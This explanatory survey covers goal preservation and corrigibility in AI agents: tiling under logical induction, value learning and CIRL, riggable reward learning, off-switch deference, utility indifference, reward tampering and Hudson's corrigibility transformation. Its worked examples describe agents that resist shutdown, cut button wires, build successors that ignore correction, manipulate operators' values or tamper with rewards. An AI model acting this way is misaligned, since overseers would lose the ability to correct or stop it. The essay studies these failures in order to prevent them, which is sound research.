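The usual argument for the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has done more calculation than the agent can always find such bets about mathematics. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent's probabilities not be easy to exploit, where "easy" refers to how complex the betting strategy is and how much computation it takes. These probabilities improve over time and can cover claims about the agent's own future beliefs, which is what a tiling theorem needs.

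In 2018, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor described two attempts to use this. In one, an agent using logical induction eventually came to trust its own choices over any alternative list of actions that it could compute quickly in advance, but only for a fixed number of steps. This result doesn't help much with a successor that is as hard to predict as the agent itself. Extending the number of steps is also difficult, because small doubts accumulate. If the risks are independent, an agent that is 99.9% sure at each step that its successor will continue the plan is only about 37% sure that the plan will survive 1,000 steps.

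The other attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, covered only one step ahead. It assumed a fair environment and an agent that trusts its later estimates. It also required "I will act" to be worth the same as the particular action the agent will take, a condition that causal decision theory can fail. For example, a causal agent might play a game where it wins by choosing heads or tails differently from the guess of a predictor that is always right. The agent learns to choose at random. It then values heads and tails at half a win each, but expects to lose whichever it chooses.

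The remaining condition is that the agent can work out what any other program would do next, so that it can copy that program's move without becoming that program. In Diffractor's example, the environment rewards an agent for doing the hamster dance, but the agent only half remembers the steps. A program that knows the dance would do better, so an agent that can't work out that program's next move has a reason to turn into it, even though the environment is fair.

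Diffractor was dissatisfied with the proof because it needs exact equalities that logical induction achieves only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores by taking random actions, but without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes become increasingly meaningless. After a reader questioned the assumption about trusting later estimates, Diffractor became less confident that it held in every case the proof needs.

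Combining logical induction with UDT creates further problems, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything before it has done much computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is useful. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin is biased by an unknown amount and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on how the agent would respond to those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the probability of heads and pays only if the estimate is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays.

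Nobody has shown how to get the same behaviour for calculations. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's complete list of beliefs. But a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that states all those probabilities is longer than any sentence that has one. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that gives such sentences suitable probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further constraints would allow a tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

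### Learning how good one's choices are

The 2026 note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the faith assumption. Its simplest result follows from the five steps above. If the machine undervalues its unknown choice by at most ε, the error enters at step 3 and no other step enlarges it, so the machine values a modification at most ε more than staying unmodified. With the earlier numbers, the machine might sacrifice up to 20 diamonds to force shaft 7.

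The note then considers an agent that faces the same decisions many times and learns from the results. Suppose that each combination of actions has a stable average reward, and that the agent keeps trying every combination, but more and more rarely. Its estimates should then become accurate, and the average advantage it sees in modifying itself should shrink to zero. The agent can learn a modification's value without installing it. Under fine-grained fairness, drilling shaft 7 by choice is worth the same as having to drill it, so the machine can learn that value by trying shaft 7.

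This seems right under those conditions, but they are restrictive. The agent chooses the actions for two observations together, which reintroduces some of UDT 1.1's joint calculation. The result also requires repeated decisions, whereas an agent might hand over control to a successor only once. Since each modification still forces a single entry, the result doesn't cover a rewrite that cancels the commitment to explore. The note also has a version without exploration, which is less convincing because it seems to require the agent to learn the value of combinations it may never try.

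Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes a different assumption. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), it drops the special class of modifications that always work and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a larger change of direction. He now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and instead studies agents that do update. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

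### What the theorems hold fixed

Every expected utility in the three proofs uses the same prior and the same utility function. A modification can force an action but can't replace either of these, so the model represents a successor with different goals only by the actions it would take. Suppose that diamonds and rubies come from the same shafts, and that a successor that values only rubies would fill in the whole table exactly as the diamond machine does. Installing it would not count as a modification, because the table would stay the same. A successor with the same utility function but a more pessimistic prior would count as one if it acted differently.

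The theorems also assume that the utility function is one fixed quantity in the agent's own language, whatever that quantity refers to, so they apply equally to a machine whose "diamond" detector responds to cubic zirconia. They show that, under their assumptions, an agent has no strict reason to change what it does, but they don't provide a test for whether a rewritten goal is the same as the original.

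The fixed prior is itself a problem. In *Coherent Care*, Demski acknowledges that UDT can't recommend anything until someone supplies a prior, and that it is unclear what the prior should contain, such as which mathematical truths. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* points out that an agent that always acts on its original prior also fails to learn in some senses. Proposals under that name would let some of the prior's probabilities change. The three theorems wouldn't automatically apply to an agent whose prior changes, because their proofs use one prior throughout.

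### The verdict on the five changes

For the diamond machine, the verdicts depend on what each change would do to the table of actions:

| Change | Effect on the table | Updateless diamond machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | None, if the machine already picks the best actions | Has nothing to gain |
| 2. Rescaled utility | None | Indifferent |
| 3. Added requirement | Forces quiet actions | Refuses if this would lose diamonds |
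| 4. New physics | Not defined until someone translates *u* | Outside the model |
| 5. Corrected target | Forces actions that produce gems | Refuses if this would lose diamonds |

This model, like the realistic agent's, ignores the time and resources that computation takes. Policy fairness also excludes any environment that rewards an agent for thinking faster while its outward behaviour stays the same. A real machine that is still working out its plan for noon might well prefer a better planner, but the theorems don't yet cover that sort of uncertainty.

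The carbon seller case turns out differently for an updateless machine than for a causal one. If the seller predicts whether the machine will be quiet, even from an old copy of its code, an updateless machine can be quiet without changing its utility function, because being quiet gets it the carbon. It therefore doesn't need the added requirement. But if the seller requires a term for noise in the code, regardless of how the machine behaves, the environment is unfair and the theorems don't apply.

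The machine judges the corrected target by *u*, as the earlier maximisers did. Unlike them, when it learns that the designers wanted gems, it doesn't even revise the probabilities it acts on.

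## Agents that learn what to value

The updateless machine's utility function counts diamonds, so learning that its designers wanted gems doesn't change what it pursues. A value learner would treat that news as evidence, because it is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. This is attractive to designers who can't write down exactly what they want. It also changes what keeping a goal could mean, because the agent's opinion about what is valuable should change as it learns.

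### Two ways to learn a goal

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent with many candidate utility functions and a fixed rule that assigns each one a probability based on the evidence. An alternative design gives the agent a single utility function and a mechanism that replaces that function when new lessons arrive.

Suppose the designers meant the agent to pursue either diamonds or gems, with probability 1/2 each. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10 and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. A lesson would reveal which goal is right.

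The goal-replacing machine currently counts diamonds. By its present function, it expects 10 points if it avoids the lesson but only 5 if it takes the lesson, because there is an even chance that its successor will make gems. It therefore blocks the lesson. Dewey's agent expects 5 points if it avoids the lesson, because it has to guess, and 10 if it takes the lesson, so it would give up as much as 5 points to learn.

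The difference comes from how Dewey's agent scores an action:

value(action) = Σ P(h | action) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and *U* is a candidate utility function. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent scores each possible future by the mixture of utility functions it would hold if that future came about. If the rule gave full probability to whichever function was stored in memory, this would be the hedonistic agent that installed "return 1". The design works only if the rule does not count tampering with memory as evidence about what is valuable.

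Armstrong calls the goal-replacing machine's problem "motivated value selection". In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) shows how it could arise in a system that learns from labelled examples. Suppose the system currently gives high ratings to outcomes full of cheap robots that imitate happy people. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer robots. If it can remove its own learning mechanism, it may do so, because that action has the highest rating. Its designers could try to protect the learning mechanism, but Soares doubts that the protection would hold once the system could model itself and plan its own modifications.

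Dewey's agent has a reason to keep the mechanism only while it expects the lessons to be useful. It also has to notice gaps in the examples and ask about them, since the person preparing them might never think to include a robot imitating happiness. It could still ask the important questions too late. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains matter only long after the programmers have lost interest.

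### Learning from what a person does

Dewey's formula needs a source for its probabilities, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a person's behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would make someone's behaviour sensible. But a robot that adopted those rewards as its own would want coffee for itself after watching people drink it in the morning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to get reward for the human, and learning only improves its estimate of what the human finds rewarding.

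CIRL is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world and a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions. The parameter θ represents what the human values. It never changes, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it based on what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ.

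In their example, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is really 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot assumes the human acts this way, it concludes θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the human does better by teaching than by demonstrating the most efficient behaviour.

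Without teaching, the robot may learn less than one would expect. Suppose a person who wants diamonds always visits the diamond dealer, while a person who would be happy with any gem is equally likely to visit the diamond dealer or the ruby dealer. If the two goals start out equally likely, a visit to the diamond dealer raises the probability of the first goal only to 2/3, however rational the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such a ceiling exists whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for the other. If the two goals always recommend the same actions, the robot can never distinguish them by watching.

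People may also not yet know how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a program that watches someone who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's rewards and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### What a value learner keeps

A value learner keeps its goal by keeping three things: its prior over utility functions, the rule that links evidence to values, and whose values count. Its estimate of those values is meant to change. One can test each of the three by offering the machine a successor that differs in that respect. If the lesson about diamonds and gems now takes away 2 points, the machine's expected score is 8 if it learns and 5 if it guesses.

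- **A different prior.** A successor that starts out 95% sure of diamonds would expect 9.5 from making them at once, so it would skip the lesson. The present machine values that plan at 5 and refuses.
- **A different rule.** A successor that interpreted every answer as "diamonds" would always make diamonds. The present machine values this at 5 at most and refuses.
- **Different people.** A successor might pay for the same lesson from a rival firm. If the firm's wishes are unrelated to the designers', it would serve the right goal half the time, which is worth 5 − 2 = 3. The present machine refuses.

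A machine that is open-minded about diamonds and gems still protects these three things, much as the original diamond machine protects *u*. This is because the inner sum in Dewey's formula, Σ P(U | h) × U(h), gives one number to each complete history, so it is itself a utility function, and it stays the same while the probabilities change. A value learner that judges its successors realistically will use this function to do so.

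The machine doesn't have to keep every part of itself, though. Once it is certain that the designers want gems, it may delete the prior, the rule and the other candidates and install a plain gem-counter, as in Omohundro's storage case. If it is wrong about what the designers want, it can no longer discover the mistake.

An agent's ability to learn could also decline more gradually. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on agentic safety, describe an agent that simplifies its concepts to do better on a narrow measure. It may discard distinctions that did not affect its reward but that it needs in order to represent fairness or consent. It would then treat people's corrections about fairness or consent as noise or isolated exceptions.

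### Rigging the answer

The calculation that favoured learning assumed that the machine couldn't alter the fact it was learning. If the machine can affect the answer, it may do better by choosing a convenient one.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker goal is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1. In the paper, a learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history, like P(U | h) in Dewey's formula.

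The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment. The agent's actions can then reveal it but not change it. Formally, there must be a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum is over environments. The process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent will end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone who updates properly on evidence can't expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction.

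The child's case depends on what the child believes about the parents:

| Belief about the parents | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides |
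| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it then gets 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would get it 1 as a doctor. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father is 1 point better. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead to a guaranteed loss like this one.

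An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

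Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child's problem on a small grid, with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They took the mother's answer as correct. In one test, both parents were certain to answer "doctor". The agent learned not to ask, because until it asked, it gave each career half the weight, so its expected reward for taking the money was 4.9. It took the money and got −0.1 by the correct reward function. An agent with an uninfluenceable process went straight to the stethoscope and got 0.9.

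That agent acted on what the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing from forgery, because a forged note is no evidence of what that person would have written. They show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way.

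The drawback is that the designers have to get a lot right beforehand, including the definition of "asking a parent". A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so one that the agent can't manipulate is hard for its designers to repair.

### Deferring to people

Uncertainty about what its designers value can give a machine a reason to let them stop it. Suppose it has a plan that they would value at either 10 or −8, with equal probability. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the plan first is worth 5 on average if the designers approve it when it is good and reject it when it is bad.

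The advantage of deferring depends on the designers' judgement. If they make the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 5 − 9*e*, which is better than acting immediately as long as *e* is below 4/9. But if the machine is certain that the plan is worth 10, deferring is worth 10 − 10*e*, so it won't defer to anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, in its model, if the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave the off-switch working only if it is uncertain. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that the machine's uncertainty and the human's rationality also determine when deference is best in a range of simple games.

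In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that earlier results of this kind assume the AI system has well-founded beliefs about the human's rewards. In Carey's game, the system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human advises. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which brings her average result down to −1.05 at best.

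Adding a shutdown command doesn't fix this, because the faulty system expects more value from continuing than from shutting down. It is uncertain about θ but not about the sign. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey the command, the human can average 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then a shutdown, since the working system gets her 1 and the faulty one shuts down. But the faulty system will, if it can, avoid situations where the command works.

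Carey concludes that designers need a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system has errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a related aim, treating the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task.

Even without a bug, an AI that is uncertain about its utility function may still resist shutdown. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI with three candidate utility functions. The AI starts acting on one, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and infers that this candidate is wrong. It then gives each of the other two a probability of 1/2. To add some numbers, suppose the best compromise between those two is worth 5, while the humans would achieve 7, as measured by the right function, if the AI shut down. Shutting down is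 then better than the compromise. But if the AI could instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knew which function was right, and achieve 9, it would resist.

Once the AI has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer to the humans, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist in the meantime. Making the right function impossible to discover doesn't help, because the AI then couldn't learn about it from the humans' behaviour either and would have no reason to trust them over itself. It would act on a fixed average of the candidate functions.

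None of this matters if the learning rule reliably leads to what the designers value. According to Arbital, designers with such a rule could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. The argument is against relying on the AI's uncertainty to protect them if the rule is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is trying to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is and could ask, but no answer would make it reconsider the paperclips.

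This seems a strong objection to treating uncertainty as a complete solution, though a machine that defers only while it is learning could still be safer than one that never defers. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists indifference and ignorance as other ways to get an agent to accept correction, and neither requires the agent to have anything left to learn.

### When the human changes

CIRL assumes that θ is fixed, but people's values change, and a machine that someone uses every day may be one of the causes. If a person behaves differently because their values have changed, a CIRL robot can only treat the new behaviour as more evidence about the same θ, and may conclude that it had misunderstood the person before.

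*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which θ can change and the AI's actions can affect it. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them but will become a conspiracy theorist if he sees them. The first one is worth −100 by Bob's values at the time, and each later one is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three in a row are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even after he had come to like them, while the converted Bob would want it to always show them, so no policy is best by both sets of values.

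"Bob's values" could therefore name several different targets. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, and find that each either gives the AI a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or is too cautious. Five of them are:

| Values that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | The AI gains by making Bob easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
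| Those he has at the start | The AI may keep him from changing his mind |
| Those he would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping him improve on them |
| All those he could have, with the AI acting only if none of them prefers inaction | In Bob's case, inaction is the only option |

Even an AI that serves a person's initial values can have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him after he wants to stop.

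The same numbers can fit stories in which different values seem right. The original Bob's values may seem the obvious ones to count, but if the story is instead about someone who dreads learning to swim and is glad of it afterwards, the later values seem the better guide. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure sometimes can't determine which values are the right target. Somebody then has to choose, and that choice becomes part of what the machine preserves.

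Soares noticed that a machine which models its operator's preferences might manipulate the operator into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. Even asking a question affects a person, so a machine that interacts with people can't avoid all influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting it. The method compares the preferences a person would have under the AI's policy with those they would have under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over time and the speed of change. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. Choosing the baseline is again a decision about which changes are acceptable.

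*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is a θ to learn. If some human values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, a person may have no true utility function. A CIRL robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none. It would keep looking for the utility function that fits best and might become confident in it.

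### The verdict on the five changes

The table compares a machine that holds *u* until a lesson replaces it with a value learner that is trying to serve its designers:

| Change | Goal-replacing machine | Value learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster planner | Accepts if it expects more diamonds | Accepts if it expects to serve its designers better |
| 2. Rescaled utility | Indifferent | Indifferent if every candidate changes in the same way |
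| 3. Added requirement | Refuses if it would lose diamonds | Accepts if the evidence suggests that its designers want quiet |
| 4. New physics | Needs a translation of *u* | Needs a translation of every candidate, and of "designers" |
| 5. Corrected target | Refuses, and avoids lessons that would cause it | Accepts if gems were among its candidates |

Rescaling a utility function can now change what the agent chooses. Suppose the value learner gives equal probability to a function that counts diamonds and one that counts rubies, and can make either 10 diamonds or 12 rubies. Making diamonds has an expected utility of 5 and making rubies 6, so it makes rubies. If someone replaces only the diamond function *u* with 2*u* + 3, the expected utilities become 11.5 for diamonds and 7.5 for rubies, so it makes diamonds. Each function still ranks outcomes as before, but a diamond now counts for twice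 as much relative to a ruby. A value learner's goal therefore includes the relative scales of its candidate functions, and the designers' behaviour may reveal little about those scales.

The value learner is the first of these machines to accept the corrected target because of what the designers meant. The evidence about gems changes its estimate, while its prior, its learning rule and the people it serves stay the same. But the machine can accept the correction only if its prior gave gems some probability. If every candidate goal in the prior was a way of counting diamonds, the machine could learn what size or colour of diamond the designers preferred, but no amount of evidence would convince it that they meant gems.

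## Goals that allow correction by others

Designers might want to be able to correct an agent even if no evidence would persuade it to change its goal. Researchers call an agent that allows this corrigible. Corrigibility requires every self-modification and successor to preserve the agent's willingness to let the designers replace its goal at any time, whereas the usual requirement is to preserve the goal itself.

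### Criteria for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set at least four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

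Soares and colleagues argue that adding penalties to the utility function for lying or for blocking an off-switch would still leave a machine with a reason to manipulate its designers. A machine built to make diamonds would benefit if its designers believed that diamonds were what they had wanted, so it would search for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build a machine that has no reason to run this search.

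"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case of correction, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build only successors that also obey the button. Until the button is pressed, it should pursue its normal goal.

### Compensating the agent for a switch

Suppose a button switches the diamond machine from *u* to *v*, a function that counts gems. The machine thinks the button is equally likely to be pressed or not, and expects to make 40 gems if it is pressed and 100 diamonds if it isn't. If the machine uses *v* when the button is pressed and *u* when it isn't, leaving the button alone has an expected value of (100 + 40)/2 = 70. Cutting the button's wire would reduce its output by 10 diamonds but guarantee the other 90, so it cuts the wire. If it expected 150 gems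 instead of 40, it would press the button itself.

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Armstrong, removes both motives by adding a compensating term, f:

U = u if nobody presses the button, and v + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[u | not pressed, a] − E[v | pressed, a]

*a* is what the machine does before anyone decides whether to press. Soares and colleagues use a *v* that rewards shutting down, but the algebra is the same. In the example, f is 100 − 40 = 60, so the outcome is worth 100 whether or not anyone presses. Cutting the wire is worth 90, so the machine doesn't cut it. After a press, the machine can't change f, so it makes as many gems as it can.

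Unfortunately, the compensation also removes any reason to build successors that respond to the button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose that making the machinery respond to the button takes time that costs the machine one diamond:

| Software | Diamonds if not pressed | Gems if pressed | Compensation | Total if pressed |
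|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the button | 99 | 40 | 59 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The machine writes software that ignores the button rather than software that obeys it. After a press there would be no diamonds, but the compensation rises to cover the loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however few diamonds the choice saves and however large the loss according to *v*. If neither kind of software saves diamonds compared with the other, the machine is indifferent between them. The same applies when it rewrites its own code. Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it makes agents act as if they had incorrect beliefs, so they may take bad gambles.

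The formula also makes the machine act, before the decision about the button, exactly like a diamond-maximiser that is certain nobody will press it. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The machine could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm. A machine that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

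It is also unclear how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient. An agent willing to sacrifice any amount might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits for the human's decision, and extends a weaker guarantee to agents that create others. But if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although it is possible to check a limited number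 of steps.

### Planning around a change or ignoring it

Another approach changes what the agent takes into account when it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that evaluate future outcomes using their current reward function, even though someone may change that function later. Some of these agents account for this possible change when planning, while others choose each action as if they would keep pursuing the current function.

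In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user on its route, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards directly by visiting certain squares.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
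| Uses its current function and plans around changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores changes | Passes the user, who corrects it, and gathers diamonds |

Suppose the diamond machine's shortest route to a mine passes designers who will switch its goal to gems, and a detour would let it avoid them but collect only 99 diamonds instead of 100. If the machine accounts for the switch, it expects no diamonds from the shortest route, so it takes the detour. If it ignores the switch, it expects 100 diamonds from the shortest route, so it goes that way. The machine that accounts for the switch is the realistic agent from the theorems about self-modification. The machine that ignores it resembles the ignorant agent, which doesn't foresee the effects of a rewrite. That failure looked like a defect when the risk was that the agent would break its own computer.

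Everitt and colleagues show that the planning agent may have a reason to preserve its reward function, while the ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. Both results assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which again excludes the carbon seller who reads the machine's code. The ignoring agent has no reason to resist changes to its function, whether they come from its designers or from a stranger. Which design is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

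Two standard learning algorithms may differ in this way without anyone intending it. SARSA may plan around changes because it learns from the actions the agent actually goes on to take, while Q-learning may ignore them because it assumes the best available action will follow.

Ignoring changes to its own reward function doesn't ensure that an agent will build correctable successors, though. If the diamond machine builds a separate robot, it predicts the robot's future along with the rest of the world's. It can foresee that the robot may make fewer diamonds if the designers can switch it to gems, so the machine has the usual reason to build a robot they can't switch.

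Everitt and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches to correction by building a value learner that ignores future changes to its learning process. If its prior left out gems, the designers could replace the prior, and the machine would have no reason to stop them.

### A goal that accepts updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. The method has four steps:

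1. Give the machine a free way to refuse any update sent through a designated channel. Every action then has a version that refuses updates and a version that accepts them.
2. Predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the machine refused.
3. Use this prediction as the reward for both versions, and add a small bonus, δ, to the one that accepts.
4. Make the machine care only about this immediate reward.

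In symbols, with Q for the predicted value under the original goal:

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

Suppose there is an even chance that the designers will send an update that switches the diamond machine to gems. With a bonus of 1, its options are worth:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
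| Work and accept updates | 50 | 101 |
| Cut the wire and refuse updates | 90 | 90 |
| Cut the wire and accept updates | 90 | 91 |

The machine works and accepts updates. It gains nothing by cutting the wire, because refusing an update would already protect its original goal without any loss, and the new reward makes accepting better than refusing. The machine gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also has no reason to build the arm that presses the button on tails. If it refused the resulting update, the coin would still have landed tails, so the gamble is worth 5 with or without the arm.

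Hudson calls a goal corrigible if making proper updates ineffective in any chosen set of situations wouldn't change the agent's best actions. Hudson proves that the transformation produces such a goal without making the agent worse at its original goal before an update arrives. The performance comparison assumes that the world doesn't otherwise react to what the agent's goal is. Designers also have to ensure that disrupting the channel has a downside for the agent, because the method doesn't discourage disruption that has none.

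### Passing corrigibility on

A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives the machine reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. In the forum post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson achieves this by letting the machine refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants, so an update to a descendant needs the approval of every predecessor that is still active. The reward for accepting is again based on what would happen if the machine refused. The machine therefore values a correctable successor as much as an uncorrectable one, apart from any extra resources needed to build the correctable one.

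A penalty on software that ignores the button offsets that loss, but it must be larger than the whole range of values the original goal can assign. If those values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 reduces the value of that software from 100 to −1, so the machine chooses the software worth 99 instead.

The theorem assumes a known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but he offers no general definition of creating an agent. It is unclear whether the list should include publishing a design or persuading a contractor to build it. If the machine had to work out the list itself, the large penalty could bring back the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues. Hudson also argues that passing on corrigibility may be a separate problem, since we don't want a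 corrigible agent to start a nuclear war either.

### Changing one's own goal

Accepting other people's changes to a goal is different from seeking changes oneself. Hudson says that a goal encourages "goal tampering" if some actions are best only because they might change the agent's goal to a more rewarding one. The test is to cap the value of each future at its value under the old goal and check whether the best actions change. By this test, the diamond machine tampers when it adds a penalty for breaking its promise to Alice, because it gets the carbon by adding that penalty.

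The transformed goal passes the test because the machine receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. Rewriting its reward function to "return 1" would come too late to affect that reward, and the goal gives no weight to later rewards. Hudson's theorem covers some cases where training has given the agent a slightly wrong goal, but it still assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's goal, whereas Alice does.

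### The experiments

Hudson tested the transformation on a grid where an agent must cross two shutdown squares to reach its destination. Each square shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent first disables it, and only one is a designated channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both squares were active and in 92% when only the designated one was. None of the four alternatives reached 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse the signal often learned to disable the square instead, in 80% of runs when it was the only active one.

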